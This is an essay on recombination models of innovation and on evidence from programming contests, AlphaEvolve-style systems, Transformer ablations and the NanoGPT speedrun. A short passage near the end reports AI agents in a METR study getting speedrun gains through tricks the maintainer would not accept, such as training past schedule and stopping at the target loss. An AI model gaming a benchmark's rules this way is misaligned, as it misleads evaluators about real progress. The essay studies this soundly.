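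Jones answers that bad recipes may take almost no time to reject. The economist George Akerlof remarked that most combinations are probably like "chicken ice cream", which people can reject without making it. Chess grandmasters also find strong moves without examining every line of play. Perhaps only the truly good ideas take time to evaluate. In the simplest version of the model, the number of these ideas per researcher is constant.

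Very good judgement would save a great deal of testing. Of the million recipes that 20 ingredients make, only about 14 would set a record when they were tested. Researchers who could recognise those in advance would need to test only those. But their judgement has to keep improving as the number of ingredients grows. If they can discard 99.9 percent of recipes without testing them, their workload falls by a factor of 1,000, but adding ten more ingredients multiplies the number of recipes by about the same factor and cancels the saving.

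The comparison with chess also conflicts with Jones's mathematics. Grandmasters can judge an unfamiliar position because it resembles others they have seen, but Jones's derivation assumes that each recipe's quality is independent of the others, so testing one recipe reveals nothing about the next. Jones leaves related recipes to future work, but expects the result to hold if the relationship between recipes fades quickly enough.

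Steady growth might even be easier to achieve if recipes are related. If each ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount of quality, whatever else is in the recipe, researchers could test the ingredients one at a time and keep the helpful ones. They would find the best of 2^N recipes with only N tests, and its quality would still rise roughly in proportion to N. Real components often interact, so how hard the search is depends on how strongly they interact.

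### When AI helps to choose

AI could improve researchers' judgement by predicting which combinations are worth testing. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) builds a growth model around this possibility. One of its examples is Atomwise, a company whose software predicts which molecules might make good drugs.

In their model, the world has a stock of A ideas, and each researcher can use A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1 because nobody can keep up with everything. These ideas form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations, and the number of discoveries is proportional to (Z^θ − 1)/θ, where θ describes how well researchers can search. When Z is large, a 1 percent increase in Z raises discoveries by about θ percent. As θ approaches 0, the formula approaches the logarithm of Z, so discoveries rise only in proportion to the number of ideas a researcher can use. Agrawal and colleagues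 compare this to local search, in which an inventor starts from something that works and changes one element at a time.

Suppose a researcher's usable ideas increase from 20 to 40 and then to 80. Discoveries double each time if θ is 0, but rise fivefold and then 17-fold if θ is 0.1. With any fixed θ above zero, the growth rate of knowledge eventually rises without limit.

To prevent this, Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls to zero as knowledge grows. They argue that complexity will eventually overwhelm any search technology, but they also say they like the result because "we avoid unbounded increases in the growth rate". They give no evidence that θ falls. Under this assumption, better prediction speeds up growth only for a time. AI that helps researchers find and absorb existing knowledge has a lasting effect, because it raises φ. With 1 percent population growth and no duplicated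 work, increasing φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year.

The assumption needs to be stronger than stated, because θ must also fall fast enough. Suppose θ is 0.1 when a researcher can use 100 ideas, and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. With 400 usable ideas, θ is only 0.05, but the formula gives about 2,000 times as many discoveries as before. Growth still explodes even though θ approaches zero. To prevent this, θ must fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of usable ideas.

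Jones's model and the model by Agrawal and colleagues both avoid an explosion by taking a logarithm, which turns 2^N combinations into progress proportional to N. In Jones's model, the logarithm comes from using only the best recipe and assuming that recipe quality has an exponential tail. Agrawal and colleagues count discoveries without comparing their quality, and the logarithm in their model comes from the assumption about θ.

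Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, are more pessimistic about AI. In their model, the distance between two ideas measures how different they are. Combining distant ideas is more likely to fail but earns more if it works, so each firm picks the distance with the highest expected profit. In the basic version of the model, this distance is proportional to what they call the power of AI in research. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms first combine more distant ideas and then closer ones. With full automation, the distance falls to zero, and Bazzichi and colleagues conclude that knowledge would stop growing.

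The collapse follows from their formula for AI power, which contains the factor α^κ × (1 − α)^(1 − κ). Here α is the share of research tasks that AI performs, and κ is the share at which its power peaks. If κ is 0.6, AI power at 90 percent automation is about 73 percent of its peak. At 99 percent automation it is 31 percent, and at 100 percent it is zero, however capable the AI is, because 1 − α is zero.

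Bazzichi and colleagues justify the formula with two concerns. AI may favour well-explored fields where data is plentiful, and firms that use similar AI tools may all pursue the same ideas. Both are reasons to expect less novelty from heavily automated research, but neither implies no novelty. The formula also gives zero when AI performs no tasks, which would mean human researchers never combined distant ideas before AI existed. If the formula left some research power at both extremes, full automation could still shorten the distance between combined ideas, but not to zero.

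## Evidence that software improves by recombining earlier work

Software is a good place to check how recombination works in practice, because programmers leave an exact record of what they copy. This makes it fairly easy to find out whether people build programs out of earlier ones. Showing that recombination accelerates progress is much harder, because it requires evidence that each round makes the next improvements larger or quicker to find.

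### Contests with copyable entries

Between 1998 and 2012 the software company MathWorks ran week-long contests in its programming language, MATLAB. The problems were too hard to solve exactly in the time available, so entrants competed to find good approximate methods. Once the organisers had scored an entry, anyone could read its code, change it and submit the result. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 of these contests, each with about 120 participants.

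Every entry after the first contained at least one line from an earlier entry, and only 3.8 percent of entries had new code in half or more of their lines. Most people started from the entry then in the lead. Half of all entries had a similarity to it above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures shared lines.

In the contests Miu and colleagues studied, the best entry scored 40 times better than the first, on average. They attribute this improvement to "tweaks", which keep most of the leader's code, and "leaps", which replace most of it. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to one among entries that took the lead, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely to take the lead. But a successful leap improved the score about 11 times as much as a successful tweak (0.0033 against 0.0003 on a normalised scale). With 16 successful tweaks for each successful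 leap, tweaks added about 0.0048 for every 0.0033 from leaps, or a little over half of the total improvement.

Leaps also recombined earlier code. Successful leaps took code from about three recent entries, compared with two for successful tweaks, and often used old code in a new way.

Miu and colleagues also traced each line of code back to the entry that introduced it. The average entry copied directly from about three others but contained lines that originated in 49 entries. Successful entries combined the work of 19 contestants on average.

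The number of original sources rose during a contest, and entries with more sources tended to score closer to the leader. This correlation is weak evidence that having more sources causes better scores. Anyone who copies the leader's whole program inherits all its sources, including the sources of any lines that do nothing useful, and later entries would have both more sources and better scores even if the added sources did not help.

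Progress in these contests showed little sign of accelerating. Only about 6 percent of entries took the lead, and after the first day or two the leader became much harder to beat. Long periods without progress alternated with sudden jumps. The variety of code in circulation also fell by about 14 percent with each further tenth of a contest's entries, or roughly three quarters over a whole contest, so participants had increasingly similar code to combine. Miu and colleagues suggest that variety fell because the contests ruled out new kinds of functionality, so a better entry replaced the old leader without creating a new use for anyone's code.

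Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) followed up on the same contests in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*. They found that people who switched between copying and innovating made most of the progress, while habitual copiers and pure innovators contributed less. The NanoGPT speedrun is a similar public contest among AI researchers, in which each record for training a small language model builds on earlier code.

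### What copying adds

The MATLAB study has no comparison group, so we can't tell how much worse the programs would have been without copying. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran an experiment with one. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, and gave them two weeks to write an algorithm that would annotate genetic sequences quickly and accurately. The problem came from Harvard Medical School.

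Boudreau and Lakhani matched participants by skill and randomly divided them into three groups of about 245. In the open group, everyone could read each submission as soon as it arrived. In the closed group, people could see each other's scores but could not read each other's code until the end. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

| | Open | Mixed | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
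| People who submitted anything | 33 | 43 | 46 |
| Submissions | 99 | 236 | 319 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 19 | 25 | 27 |
| Best final score | 100 | 83 | 71 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 94 | 61 | 47 |
| Median final score | 11 | 24 | 13 |

The open group produced the best program with less than a third of the closed group's submissions. Its active members reported working an average of 10 hours, compared with 14 in the closed group. Thirty of the 33 read other people's code, looking at about 34 submissions each. Openness mainly improved the top scores, but the median score was slightly lower than in the closed group.

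Three experts recorded which of ten basic techniques each submission used, and each combination of techniques counted as one approach. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, the three groups together tried only 56. The open group tried fewer than the closed group, partly because it made fewer submissions. Its members also seem to have converged, since each tried 1.67 approaches on average, compared with 1.96 in the closed group. Every open submission used an approach that ranked in the top half by the best score anyone achieved with it. This looks like the judgement Jones's model requires, in which researchers skip bad recipes without testing them, although the ranking partly reflects the open group's own high scores and so exaggerates how well people chose.

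Each rule had only one trial, though the mixed group's best score reassuringly fell between those of the other two groups. The prizes also differed. In the open group, half the money went to people whose earlier code the winners credited, which halved the prizes for final programs and may explain some of the drop in effort. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that openness would produce better programs elsewhere.

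Even if the result generalises, it doesn't show that progress accelerates. Reuse raised the level participants reached within two weeks, but a one-off saving from not having to rediscover what others already knew would have the same effect. Over a longer period, the narrower search could even slow progress, and Boudreau and Lakhani worry that an open system might settle on an inferior approach.

### Why simple parts come first

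In both kinds of contest, people learned from the scores which programs were worth copying. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) uses a simulation to study what happens when the intermediate steps get no such feedback.

Their program builds logic circuits, which turn binary inputs into binary outputs. It starts with a single component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. At each step it randomly wires together between 2 and 12 existing components and compares the result with a list of goals, such as adding two numbers. It keeps the new circuit if it comes closer to a goal than any existing circuit, or if it does the same job as an existing circuit using fewer resources. The new circuit can then be used as a component in later circuits.

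Within 250,000 steps, the program found circuits that add two 4-bit numbers. With a shorter list of goals chosen for their relevance to addition, it found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. More than 10^177,554 possible functions have the same number of inputs and outputs as an 8-bit adder, so the program would have had almost no chance of finding the right one directly.

Adders add numbers much as people do on paper, one column at a time, carrying where necessary. A circuit called a full adder handles one column, and several joined together can add longer numbers. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list of goals, the program didn't find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

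Intermediate goals break one extremely unlikely event into several less unlikely ones. Suppose a circuit requires six correct choices, and a random choice is correct one time in ten. Getting all six right at once takes a million attempts on average. If the first three correct choices make a useful circuit, the program finds it after about 1,000 attempts, keeps it, and needs about 1,000 more for the other three. Without a goal that rewards the intermediate circuit, the program discards it and still needs about a million attempts.

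The choice of intermediate goals also matters. When Arthur and Polak replaced them with arbitrary functions of the same size, the program did worse. It also often failed when the final goals were arbitrary functions. Addition suits this method because large adders repeat the structure of small ones. Recombination may therefore work much better on software problems that break down into familiar smaller problems than on others.

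Progress in the simulation was slow at first and then came in bursts. Once the program had a circuit for OR with two inputs, for example, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. But each step ended as soon as the program found a useful circuit, so the number of circuits couldn't grow faster than linearly over the whole run. The number in use sometimes fell, because a new circuit could make many old ones obsolete at once.

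### Tools that become useful later

A software development tool that seems nearly useless today may become important once a developer has other tools to use with it. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, studied this with a catalogue of 1,158 software products and the 993 development tools used to make them. They define a tool's usefulness as the number of products a developer can make with it, given the other tools the developer has.

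A developer who has one of the c tools a product needs must also have the other c − 1 to make it. Doubling the toolkit roughly doubles the chance of having each of those tools, so it multiplies the number of such products the developer can make by about 2^(c − 1). More exactly, Fink and colleagues proved that the average number of c-tool products that use a given tool is proportional to C(n, c)/n, where n is the size of the toolkit and C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c tools from it.

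In a hypothetical example, a developer with 40 tools can use tool A in eight two-tool products and tool B in only one five-tool product. With 80 tools, A is useful in about 16 products and B in about 18. With 160 tools, A is useful in about 33 and B in about 312.

Such reversals were common in the software catalogue. JavaScript and the code-tracking system Git rose in the rankings as the toolkit grew, while Google Apps and the email service SendGrid fell. A developer who always picked the tool most useful at the time could at first make about ten times as many products as one who planned for a full toolkit, but later fell behind.

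In this calculation the number of products grows much faster than the number of tools. When Fink and colleagues did the same calculation with recipes, tripling the ingredients from about 127 to 381 raised the number of possible dishes from 597 to 56,498. These results are weak evidence of acceleration, because almost any fixed catalogue of products with many parts would give a similar curve, even if inventors had filled the catalogue more and more slowly. The developer in the calculation also knows every design in advance and only has to acquire the parts. Growth stops when the toolkit is complete, because the catalogue contains no further products.

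### Libraries in everyday programming

A library is a package of ready-made code that a program can import. Mészáros and Wachs (2024), in *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, examined library imports in code posted from 2008 to 2024 on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Across 12 programming languages, they recorded when each library first appeared in a post and when each pair of libraries first appeared together.

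In all 12 languages, new libraries became rarer relative to the number of posts, while new pairs of libraries kept appearing at a nearly constant rate per post. The patent record has the same pattern. The slowdown in new libraries may be slightly exaggerated, because Mészáros and Wachs left out libraries that appeared in fewer than ten later posts, and the newest libraries had little time to reach ten.

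This is good evidence that programmers keep finding new combinations, but it counts against a simple recombination loop. The 4,366 Python libraries in the study can form about 9.5 million pairs. If more possibilities led directly to more discoveries, the number of new pairs per post should have risen, but it didn't. Programmers rely heavily on a few libraries, and fewer than 20 account for half of all Python imports. A post also has room for only so many imports, so this measure could not have shown explosive growth anyway.

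Like the urn model, this study measures time by activity rather than in years, so more posting would bring new pairs sooner even if the stock of libraries had no feedback effect. The steady rate may also depend on newcomers, since people with ten or fewer earlier posts were about three times as likely to introduce a new pair as those with more than a hundred.

Combining two libraries for the first time doesn't necessarily improve software. In *Novelty Begets Long-Term Popularity, But Curbs Participation*, Fang, Herbsleb and Vasilescu (2024) tried to measure whether unusual combinations are more valuable. They started with 70,891 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. For each pair of packages, they compared how often projects used both with how often this would happen if packages were shuffled at random between projects. A project counts as atypical if it combines packages that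 are rarely used together.

Over their first five years, atypical projects received slightly more stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Being in the most atypical quarter of projects rather than the most conventional quarter was associated with 3.3 more stars, compared with an average of 123 per project. Fang and colleagues found no clear relationship between atypicality and downloads, which are arguably a better measure of use. Atypical projects were also slightly more likely to be abandoned, perhaps because fewer people knew all the packages involved. Abandoned projects are less attractive to build on, so some new combinations may add little to the stock of software that others can use.

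Teng's estimates of how much recombination contributes to growth come only from drug data, so they tell us little about software.

### Language models that modify a pool of programs

Since 2023, researchers have automated the cycle of copying, changing and scoring. Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early example, and its successor, AlphaEvolve, came out in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a pool of programs that might solve a problem. A language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

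 *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this loop to natural selection.

AlphaEvolve then returns only correct, high-scoring programs to the pool, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a method for computing on encrypted data. AlphaEvolve also keeps programs that differ in features such as length and complexity, which guards against the loss of variety that occurred in the MATLAB contests.

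Researchers can test what the pool contributes with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve and compares three versions of it. The full version has a pool and several methods for choosing and combining programs. The "naive" version has a pool without those methods. The third has no pool, so the language model gets the same starting program every time. On a problem about packing 32 circles into a square, only the full version beat AlphaEvolve's published result, so having a pool was not enough. With 26 circles, the naive version matched the full one but needed more than twice as many evaluations.

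Another ablation bears more directly on recombination. Versions that only refined a single line of descent did not beat AlphaEvolve, but versions that showed the language model two or three other programs for inspiration did. At least on these problems, drawing on several programs seems to work better than repeatedly tweaking one.

A pool can also run short of new material. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested a system called DeepEvolve with and without the ability to look up outside research. On a task that involved predicting molecular properties, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without outside research and to 0.815 with it, so the system achieved only a quarter of the larger gain by itself. On a circle-packing task, the score rose from 0.389 to 2.735 without research and to 2.981 with it, so the system achieved about nine tenths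 of the larger gain by itself. Outside ideas evidently matter much more for some problems than for others. In both the MATLAB contests and DeepEvolve, improvements tended to come in sudden jumps.

These searches also tend to level off. In a comparison on scientific data processing, *CVEvolve* (2026) reports that OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, stopped improving by 500 rounds and another system, ERA, by 300. The newer CVEvolve system, which lets the language model inspect the data and write its own tests within each round, reached an error of 0.12 on data held back from the search, compared with 0.23 for OpenEvolve and 0.50 for ERA. A better search method thus got past the point where more rounds of recombination had stopped improving OpenEvolve's results.

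Levelling off on a single problem doesn't rule out acceleration across software as a whole. Many of these problems have a best possible answer, and gains must shrink as programs approach it. On one mathematical inequality, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve reached 1.50316 and a later system improved this only to 1.50313. AlphaEvolve's pool also consists of candidate solutions to one problem, whereas Arthur and Polak's program reused its circuits for many goals. A better test would carry useful parts from one problem to the next and check whether each new problem took fewer evaluations to solve than the last.

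## Whether separate improvements multiply when used together

Forecasters usually multiply efficiency gains, which is correct if each change acts on a different factor of the total compute. For example, the compute needed to train a model is the number of training steps times the compute per step. Halving the number of steps and cutting the compute per step to a third reduces the total by a factor of six.

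Two changes can also save the same work. Suppose half of a training set is duplicates. Deleting them doubles training speed. A rule that skips examples the model already predicts well also doubles it, if those examples are mostly the duplicates. Using both makes training only slightly more than twice as fast.

Some pairs of improvements speed up a program by more than the product of their separate speedups. Suppose a program spends 60 seconds preparing data and 40 seconds on calculations. Doubling the speed of preparation cuts the total from 100 seconds to 70, a speedup of 1.43 times, and doubling the speed of the calculations instead cuts it to 80, a speedup of 1.25 times. The product of these speedups is 1.79, but the two changes together cut the total to 50 seconds, a speedup of 2 times.

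Multiplying the gains from two changes is right only if each change saves the same percentage with or without the other, and at every scale. Epoch AI points out that effective compute assumes the percentage is the same at every scale, because it treats the performance curves of the old and new methods as parallel lines.

This matters most for forecasts that calculate a total from a list of separate improvements. It matters less for forecasts that extend a measured trend in total efficiency, because the trend already includes the interactions.

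### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption on the Transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models. Their model had 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on C4, a collection of web text, using 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

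Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 5.3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. This is a poor result, but it was the lowest loss that every version reached.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Separate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which transforms signals within a layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
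| Position encoding, which marks the order of tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation, which rescales signals | LayerNorm, after each layer | RMSNorm, before each layer | 1.87 for the position, 1.09 for the type |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

These gains multiply to 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues then trained a "Retro" Transformer with the older version of all four components and found that the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient.

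They made a similar comparison with an LSTM, the older type of network. Multiplying all the separate gains since then predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. This adds little to the first result, because nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four changes. Dividing 21.7 by the predicted gain from those changes, 3.55, leaves a gain of 6.1 times for the move from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Dividing 7.9 by their measured gain, 1.33, leaves 5.9 times.

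The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to models of many sizes, but they report in a footnote that individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9 instead. The 2.7 seems fairer to compare with 3.55, since the separate gains also come from models of a single size. The 1.33 also depends on extending the curves beyond the data, which cover only runs of at least 10^16 FLOP, while a modern Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15. Multiplying may have overstated the combined gain by a factor of 2.7 if the 1.33 is right, or by a factor of only 1.3 if the 2.7 is right.

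Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. A Ford Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Judging progress in engines by this test would exaggerate it. Repeating the test with the gearbox and every other part, then multiplying the results, would exaggerate total progress many times over.

Improvements are "sub-multiplicative" when their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. This doesn't necessarily mean that they interfere with each other, because the result can depend on how the separate gains are measured. Suppose a new engine and a new gearbox together double a car's performance, but neither helps without the other. Removing either one halves performance, so each appears to be worth a factor of 2. Their product is 4 but the true gain is 2, so the pair looks sub-multiplicative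 when tested by removal. Adding either one alone to the old car gains nothing, which predicts a total gain of only 1, so the same pair looks super-multiplicative when tested by addition.

Improvements that duplicate each other would give the opposite pattern. Removing one would have little effect, because the others would provide much of the same benefit, and the product of the separate gains would be smaller than the combined gain. So if Gundlach and colleagues' result is right, at least some of the four changes must reinforce each other. Forecasters therefore shouldn't multiply gains measured by removal. Gains measured by adding a method to an older system could be too high or too low.

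### When changing one part disturbs others

Components that work well only with particular other components are harder to improve, because changing one can make the others work worse. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) calculates how much this slows progress.

In the model, a technology consists of n components, each with its own cost, and the total cost is the sum. At each attempt, an inventor picks a component at random and changes it. This also changes the components that depend on it, so d components, including the one picked, get new random costs. The inventor keeps the change if it lowers the sum of those d costs, and otherwise reverts it.

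After t attempts, the total cost is approximately

c(t) = c(0) × (t/t₀ + 1)^(−1/(γd)).

Here t₀ sets the length of an initial period of slow progress, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. For large t, this is a power law, so each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the cost by the same percentage.

With γ = 1 and d = 1, an attempt succeeds if one random cost is lower than the current one. Once the cost has halved, this is half as likely. With d = 4, the sum of four new costs must be lower than the sum of the four current ones. Once that sum has halved, this is a sixteenth as likely, because all four new costs have to be low. The table shows how many attempts each design needs in total, starting from the 1,000th attempt and assuming the initial period is over.

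| Efficiency (1/cost) | Attempts if d = 1 | Attempts if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 256,000 |
| 8 | 8,000 | about 4.1 million |

If the number of attempts doubles every year, efficiency also doubles every year when d is 1, but grows by only 19 percent a year when d is 4. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to efficiency is 1 − γd. This is always below 1, so progress in the model slows unless the number of attempts keeps growing.

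The total number of components affects the initial period but not the long-run rate, which depends on the component that is hardest to improve. Suppose nine components can change alone, but changing the tenth disturbs three others. The nine become cheap quickly, the tenth then makes up most of the cost, and the whole technology improves as if d were 4. Progress also becomes erratic, with long periods of little change and occasional large drops in cost when someone improves the tenth component.

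McNerney and colleagues note that manufacturing costs often fall by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, which would correspond to γd = 3. This match doesn't confirm their explanation, since many other processes produce power laws. They checked the formula against simulations of the model but did not test whether real products with more dependencies improve more slowly.

For software, the model gives a reason to divide programs into modules that programmers can change separately, which keeps d small. But it probably underestimates the rate of progress. The model's simulated inventors choose changes blindly and learn nothing from failures, whereas programmers can often foresee what a change will break and repair it. The list of components is also fixed, so nobody can add a new kind of part or redesign the system to remove a dependency. *Modeling of technological performance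 trends using design theory* (2016) objects that this model and similar ones leave out the exchange between science and technology, which is one source of such redesigns and new parts.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, many people keep improving one program that trains a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training ends when the model reaches a loss of 3.28 on web text set aside for testing. The model can use about 124 million parameters for each token, roughly as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Contestants can change almost everything else.

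| Date | Record | Speed relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 |
| April 2026 | 81 seconds | 33 |
| October 2026 | 39.9 seconds, then 6.7 seconds | 68, then 403 |

The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before it began to fall again, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account from that year.

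The list of records can't show whether the gains multiply. Each record starts from the previous one, so the percentages always multiply to the total, however the changes interact. A change that saved 3 percent in 2026 might have saved 10 percent or nothing in the original program. To find out, someone would have to add each change alone to the original program and measure the savings.

The list does show how changes build on each other. The third record introduced Muon, an optimizer (a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training). According to the record list in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), later contributors replaced one of Muon's calculations with a method called Polar Express, made Muon run faster, and then switched to a variant called NorMuon. The switch cut the time by 0.6 percent, and the next record, which adjusted NorMuon's settings, cut it by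 another 1.4 percent. Evidently, much of a new part's value can come from fitting it to the rest of the program.

Other changes displaced earlier ones. Partitioned hyperconnections, which give later layers access to the output of earlier ones, saved 0.7 percent. Four records later, a contributor replaced them with a single stored output and saved another 0.8 percent. Another record saved 2.5 percent, partly by making the input and output layers share parameters. Two records later, a contributor gave them separate parameters again for the last third of training, one of several changes that together saved 2.4 percent. Contributors also deleted whole layers. Counting records therefore overstates how many improvements the current program contains.

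### Whether the gains shrank

The percentage gain per record did not shrink. Going by the times in Brunborg's list, the 20 records after the 21st cut the time by an average of 1.2 percent each. The next 20 averaged 1.5 percent, the next 20 averaged 1.2 percent, and the next ten averaged 1.9 percent. The gains in seconds did shrink, because 1 percent of 45 minutes is 27 seconds and 1 percent of 80 seconds is less than 1 second.

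The effort needed for each record could rise even if the gain per record stays steady. In July, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, interviewed two leading contributors and asked a language model to estimate the work behind each record. From record 19 to record 82, a 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of work, with no clear trend. No single record gained more than 8 percent. The contributors said that ideas were getting scarcer but their tools and intuition were improving, and that these effects roughly cancelled out.

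METR calls these estimates highly uncertain. The detailed interviews covered only six records. The 16-hour figure excludes about another 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. The language model's estimates agreed only weakly with the contributors' own.

Some observers of earlier records thought that improvements were getting smaller and needed more code, but the amount of code is a poor guide to effort. One record in METR's study required only a small patch, which the language model estimated at about 7 hours of work, but the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments.

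The effort needed for each gain did rise sharply once, early in the contest. METR estimates that a 1 percent improvement cost about $200 of labour before record 19 and about $2,500 after it. Most of the early records applied techniques that researchers had already developed elsewhere, so the $200 figure leaves out most of the work behind them. An earlier analysis by METR (2026), published in April, broke down the 31-fold speedup of the first 77 records by where the ideas came from. Ideas imported unchanged contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

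This fits a simple account of recombination. Contestants could draw on a large stock of existing ideas at first, and progress became much more expensive once they had used the best ones. The cost then levelled off, although METR had expected it to rise and doubted that it would stay flat for much longer.

The two records of autumn 2026 then cut the time by 41 percent and 83 percent. The first combined at least six changes, including lower-precision arithmetic, fewer layers and a large lookup table for short token sequences, so the list can't show which mattered most or how they interacted.

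Brunborg's own 6.7-second record used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle. These processors build a table of the tokens that follow each short sequence in a large body of text. The model receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This made training six times faster, a bigger improvement than all the records since January 2025 combined. Part of the gain comes from data, since the table covers 37 billion tokens and the model probably never trains on many of the passages it gets hints about.

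These two records are strong evidence against the idea that the contest was running out of large improvements, but they are too few to show acceleration. McNerney and colleagues' model would predict this pattern of small steady gains followed by a large jump if a few hard-to-change components dominated the cost, but it doesn't account for the addition of a new kind of component, such as the table of hints.

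### Gains that depend on one version of a program

A gain can multiply with later gains only if it survives later changes. METR's July study gave AI agents up to $10,000 each to improve record 78. The best two, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut the time by about 1.5 percent and 1 percent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60 percent of the first gain and 50 percent of the second. Opus 4.8, for example, had the program continue training past its schedule and stop as soon as it reached the target loss. Tricks like this depend on exactly how one version of the program behaves, so the next change could easily undo them.

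Gains on one part of a program can also fail to carry over to the whole. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 over about 10,000 runs on a separate track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. This saves 2 percent of the training time only if the agents' changes don't make each step slower.

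Model size raises a similar problem. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work of Gundlach and colleagues, warns that some speedrun improvements, such as settings tuned for a very small model, may work only at one scale. But it also found that the gains were only slightly larger for the small model than in a parallel contest for a model of about 350 million parameters. Most of the progress in the larger model's contest came in essentially one step, when contributors carried over the improvements from the small model, so the collection as a whole evidently still worked in a model almost three times as large.

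Developers have also used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), used many speedrun improvements in his program nanochat. It can train a model to GPT-2's level for about $73, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. Cheaper hardware and better data explain part of that difference.

None of this shows how the improvements interact in a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues ran their removal tests on a model more than 30 times smaller than the speedrun's, and their scaling experiments suggest that the largest historical gains depend on the amount of compute. Two components that hardly affect each other in a small model could interact strongly in a large one, or the reverse. The speedrun also records only successes, so it omits any promising change that failed because it clashed with something already in the program.

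### Pairs that may be worth more together

To establish that two changes are worth more together than apart, researchers need to compare four versions of a program: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. Gundlach and colleagues came close to doing this for normalisation. They tested RMSNorm before each layer, RMSNorm after each layer, and LayerNorm before each layer. They used the fourth combination, LayerNorm after each layer, only in the Retro Transformer, which also replaced three other modern components.

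Another candidate is the Transformer with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments. Gundlach and colleagues found that a version of Adam made their Transformer 1.67 times as efficient as a simpler optimizer did. They also note that most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers, which suggests that Adam helped LSTMs less. But developers' choices are only indirect evidence. The gap for Transformers may also be partly due to tuning, since other researchers have found a much smaller one with the right settings.

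The removal tests imply that some of the four Transformer changes reinforce each other, but they don't show which ones. Two changes that reinforce each other could delay progress as well as speed it up, because researchers who test each change alone may reject both.

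## Growth patterns in established algorithm fields

The NanoGPT speedrun began in 2024, but some other fields have records that go back decades, long enough for a strong recombination loop to show up as a rising growth rate.

### Four records up to 2013

Grace measured progress in six fields, and the table shows four. SAT solvers, which engineers use to check chip designs, decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Mixed integer programming finds the best plan under constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of crews assigned to a flight.

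| Field | Pace | Period | Does it include faster hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 5 to 15 percent a year | 2007 to 2011 | Only slightly |
| Chess programs | About 50 Elo points a year | Four decades | Yes, for about half of the gain |
| Largest number factored | About 5.5 digits a year | Two decades | Yes, by an unknown amount |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubles each year | About two decades | No |

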